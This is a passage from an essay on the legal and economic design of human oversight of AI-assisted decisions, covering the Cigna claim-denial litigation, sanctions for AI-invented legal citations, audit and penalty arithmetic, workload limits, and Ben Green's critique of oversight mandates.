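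By August 2026, two of the original patients remained in the case and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked that the patients have until 29 October 2026 to apply to represent everyone in their position, with arguments on that application continuing until March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

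### Lawyers who sign invented citations

A lawyer who signs and files a document in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. She can't meet this requirement by trusting an AI system that invents cases.

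*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 4 June 2026 it listed 1,545, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). For the UK alone, the barrister Matthew Lee counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

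These figures don't show how many lawyers fail to check their work. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that many of the people involved were representing themselves. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI. Courts may also have become better at spotting fake citations.

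A court can act on false citations without determining whether AI produced them. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough but denied using generative AI to write the passage. The court removed the citations without determining where they came from, referred her for possible discipline and repeated that lawyers must verify what they cite whether or not they use AI, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

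Penalties have grown since *Mata*:

- In New York, a federal judge imposed a sanction that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the province's legal regulator $31,150 (Canadian) in costs. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who calls this the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.
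- A California lawyer lost the right to represent his clients in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and had to pay up to $10,000 in costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports.
- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

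A sanction that ends a case can hurt the client more than the lawyer, even though the client could not have known the citations were false.

### When cosmetic review pays

A penalty discourages cosmetic review only if the expected penalty is more than the organisation saves by avoiding careful review. Suppose careful review costs $20 more per item than cosmetic review, a regulator audits 2% of items, and an audit exposes a cosmetic review half the time. Each cosmetically reviewed item then has a 1% chance (0.02 × 0.5) of leading to a penalty, so the penalty must be more than $2,000 per item ($20 ÷ 0.01) for the expected penalty to exceed the $20 saved.

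Over 10,000 items, the organisation would save $200,000. The regulator would audit 200 of them and expose about 100. If the regulator fined it $500 for each, the organisation would pay $50,000 and still be $150,000 better off.

The regulator can lower the necessary penalty by auditing more items or by using better audits, such as the seeded errors described earlier:

| Items audited | Chance that an audit exposes cosmetic review | Penalty needed per exposed item |
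|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $2,000 |
| 2% | 90% | $1,111 |
| 10% | 50% | $400 |
| 10% | 90% | $222 |

The regulator could also penalise the practice instead of the individual items it catches. If it audits 200 items and each audit has an independent 50% chance of exposing the problem, it will almost certainly discover the practice. A penalty of just over $20 for every item the organisation processed would then be enough. The audits may not be independent, because reviewers coached to fool one audit could fool them all. But even if the regulator had only a 50% chance of discovering the practice, a penalty of just over $40 per item would be enough. The regulator would need good evidence that the problem was general, since otherwise it would be punishing the organisation for careful reviews as well.

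Appeals by the people affected are a poor substitute for audits. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims of $350 each, and five patients appeal and win. The insurer pays them $1,750, which it owed them anyway, and keeps $33,250.

### Why fining the reviewer doesn't work

Fining the person who signed would be simpler, but it's the firm that saves money when reviews are skipped. Suppose Ruth's firm wants her to decide 200 job applications a day. Reading one properly takes her 20 minutes, which costs the firm $20 at $60 an hour, so she can read only 24 in an eight-hour day. If she signs all 200, the firm avoids paying for the other 176 reviews, which would cost about $3,500 a day.

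The same audits would expose about two of her 200 decisions each day. A fine of $100 for each would cost her $200 a day out of pay of at most $480, and would cost the firm nothing. If she responded by reviewing carefully, she would miss her quota by 176 applications and probably lose her job, because reviewing all 200 carefully would take 59 more hours a day than she works.

A fine on the reviewer could eventually cost the firm money if applicants demanded higher pay to accept the risk. But they would need to know the quota and the risk of a fine before accepting the job, and to have better offers elsewhere. Someone who needs the work may learn about the quota and the fine only in her first week.

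Fining reviewers makes more sense when they control their own workload. A lawyer who runs her own practice decides how many cases to take and how long to spend on each. She also keeps the money she saves by not reading what she cites, so a fine falls on the person who benefits from the cosmetic review.

### A duty that the signer can't pass on

This problem has already arisen under Rule 11. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs a document can't leave it to a subordinate or partner to make sure it is sound. The signature means she has applied her own judgement. The Court also held that, as the rule then stood, judges could punish only the lawyer who signed, not her firm. Since the rule changed in 1993, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

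The 1993 version seems the better model for AI review. A personal duty means the signer can't say she assumed someone else had checked, and joint responsibility gives the firm a reason to make checking possible.

It is still hard to decide how much to blame someone who received the work too late. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers whose brief contained authorities invented by AI had all broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him was humane, and finding him in breach still upheld the duty. If late delivery became a reliable excuse, though, some lawyers would have a reason to ask for drafts at the last minute.

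A more precise certificate may also help. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that one US state has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who must confirm that every case exists is more likely to notice that she hasn't checked than one who signs a general promise of reasonable inquiry. The library also cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools, so using one doesn't replace the check.

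### Decisions reserved for a qualified person

Other laws let only licensed professionals make certain decisions. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, applies when health insurers use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or change care on that ground, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The state must also be able to inspect the software.

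California already had a similar rule. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, the patients suing Cigna rely on an older part of the same statute. They say it requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary, and that Cigna broke it even though a licensed physician signed every denial. Reserving a decision for doctors therefore does little if a doctor's signature is accepted as proof that the doctor made the decision.

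SB 1120 improves on this by stating what the doctor has to consider, including the patient's history, which a doctor can't consider without opening the file. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to measure whether their doctors catch wrong recommendations, so the state has to inspect the process to find out. The law also lets insurers approve claims automatically. That is sensible if the main worry is that patients will be refused care they need, but it doesn't address payments for useless treatment.

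### Liability, workload limits and published results

**Liability for the organisation** makes whoever set the quota pay for the harm. In the US and the UK, employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so Ruth's firm would usually have to compensate the client even if it blamed her. Blaming her might still protect the firm's reputation, reduce a regulator's penalty or support her dismissal.

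Liability lets the firm choose how to reduce the harm. It might hire more surveyors, buy a better system or stop answering questions about load limits. Its weakness is that many victims never claim. Suppose 1% of unreviewed replies are wrong, each wrong reply causes $5,000 of harm on average, and careful review catches 80% of them. Review is then worth doing, because it prevents $40 of harm per reply and costs $20. The firm saves money by reviewing if every victim claims in full, and breaks even if half do. If only 5% do, review saves the firm $2 per reply, so it has no financial reason to spend the $20.

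**Workload limits** address the quota directly. US rules for laboratories that check cervical smears and other cell samples limit each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows a little under five minutes per slide. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. The rules also require a second examination of at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that technicians judged negative. Congress ordered these reforms in 1988, after newspapers reported that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide and let them rush through hundreds a day.

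A regulator can check a workload limit using only the approval log, so it is much easier to enforce than a duty to be careful. But the limit gives reviewers time without ensuring that they use it, and a limit that suits simple replies would be too high for complicated ones. That is why the second examination in the laboratory rules matters.

**Published audit results** let clients and competitors, as well as regulators, react. If Ruth's firm had to publish that its reviewers caught 12 of 40 planted errors, a client choosing a surveyor could compare that with another firm's 35 of 40. The firm would also find it harder to reassure clients just by saying that a qualified surveyor reviews every reply. Firms would be tempted to plant easy errors, so they should also publish who chose the errors, how many there were and how often reviewers rejected correct replies. Team results are enough, and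 publishing Ruth's own score would expose her to blame for a quota she didn't set.

### What heavy liability does to reviewers

Penalties high enough to deter cosmetic review can make reviewers too cautious. Suppose Ruth has to pay $10,000 whenever she approves a wrong reply, while rejecting a correct one costs her about $1 worth of effort. It is then in her interest to reject any reply with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. But if each needless rejection costs the building owner $100 in delays, it would be better to reject only replies with more than about a 1 in 100 chance. Ruth would also reject the replies between those two thresholds, and the owner would bear the cost of the delays.

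She would be overseeing the system in a sense, since she would stop most of the wrong replies. But like Lena in the earlier example, she would also stop most of the good ones. In recruitment or medicine, a needless rejection can be as harmful as the error the reviewer feared. Counting wrongly rejected outputs as errors reduces the problem, and so does letting reviewers pass doubtful cases to a colleague without penalty.

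Heavy liability also makes scapegoats more valuable. If a firm faces a large fine unless it can show that one employee ignored its procedures, it has a strong incentive to write procedures that nobody can follow. It can tell Ruth to compare each reply with the building's file, give her 400 replies, and blame her for ignoring the instruction if something goes wrong. A regulator can remove much of the benefit by disregarding written procedures unless the firm shows that its staff had time to follow them. It should also protect reviewers who report an impossible quota, since they usually know about it first.

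### Refusing credit for review that nobody has tested

The remedies so far punish an organisation after somebody finds a problem. A regulator or court could instead give a review no legal weight until the organisation shows that the review works. Ruth's firm would then have to produce her results on realistic tests before it could cite her approvals as evidence of due care, or use them to exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. The Amsterdam court took a step in this direction when it made Uber prove what its reviewers had done.

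An organisation that relies on audits being rare has a 99% chance of getting away with each cosmetic review. If it has to produce evidence from an independent test before it gets any benefit, it can't profit from the regulator's lack of staff.

The main objection is the cost to small organisations. A firm with one surveyor might struggle to pay an outsider to plant 40 errors, and a small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Requiring evidence in proportion to the possible harm would help. A shop that uses AI to write product descriptions shouldn't need the same proof as an insurer that denies medical claims.

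### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and made two arguments against these policies. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and their overrides often fail to improve the result. The experiments described earlier largely support him, especially the one in which professionals overrode discriminatory and fair recommendations at about the same rate.

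His second argument is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer every objection to an unreliable algorithm by promising that an official will make the final decision. The promise lets the agency adopt a system it might otherwise have had to reject, and shifts accountability from the people who chose the system to the official who uses it.

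Green proposes institutional oversight instead of simply requiring a human reviewer. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that kind of decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people could do the task. The agency could then go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved the justification.

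*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a human reviewer might have. Others include justifying a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, slowing the process down and taking over when the system breaks. A reviewer who fails at one role might succeed at another. The paper criticizes laws that add a human without deciding what their role is, and recommends that lawmakers specify the role and give the reviewer what they need to perform it.

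This answers Green only in part. If Tom wants someone to listen to him, a reviewer who rarely spots the system's errors may still be worth having. But an official's politeness doesn't justify an agency's use of an inaccurate algorithm.

Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, has suggested designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased. In an earlier article on institutionalised distrust, he recommends measures such as making decisions in groups, limiting how long overseers serve and opening their work to scrutiny. On this view, poor results are a reason to design oversight better. The doctors who did better with traffic-light warnings are some evidence that better design can help, although many other attempts have produced little improvement.

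Another reply is that removing a mediocre reviewer can make things worse. If Ruth catches 30% of wrong load limits, dismissing her would let those through as well as the 70% she misses. Green could accept this, because he objects to using oversight to justify deploying a system. A law could require the firm to keep Ruth and still forbid it from citing her review as proof that an unreliable system is safe enough. The best way to combine the two positions, it seems to me, is to require that the system be good enough to justify its use at the catch rate its reviewers have actually achieved.

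Green's alternative could fail too, because councillors who must approve an algorithm might receive a 300-page justification the night before they vote and approve every algorithm they see. Publishing the test results would at least give opponents something specific to challenge. His proposal also suits governments better than private firms, since an insurer or a surveyor has no electorate to ask. A regulator would have to approve their algorithms instead, and it would need enough staff to be able to reject them.
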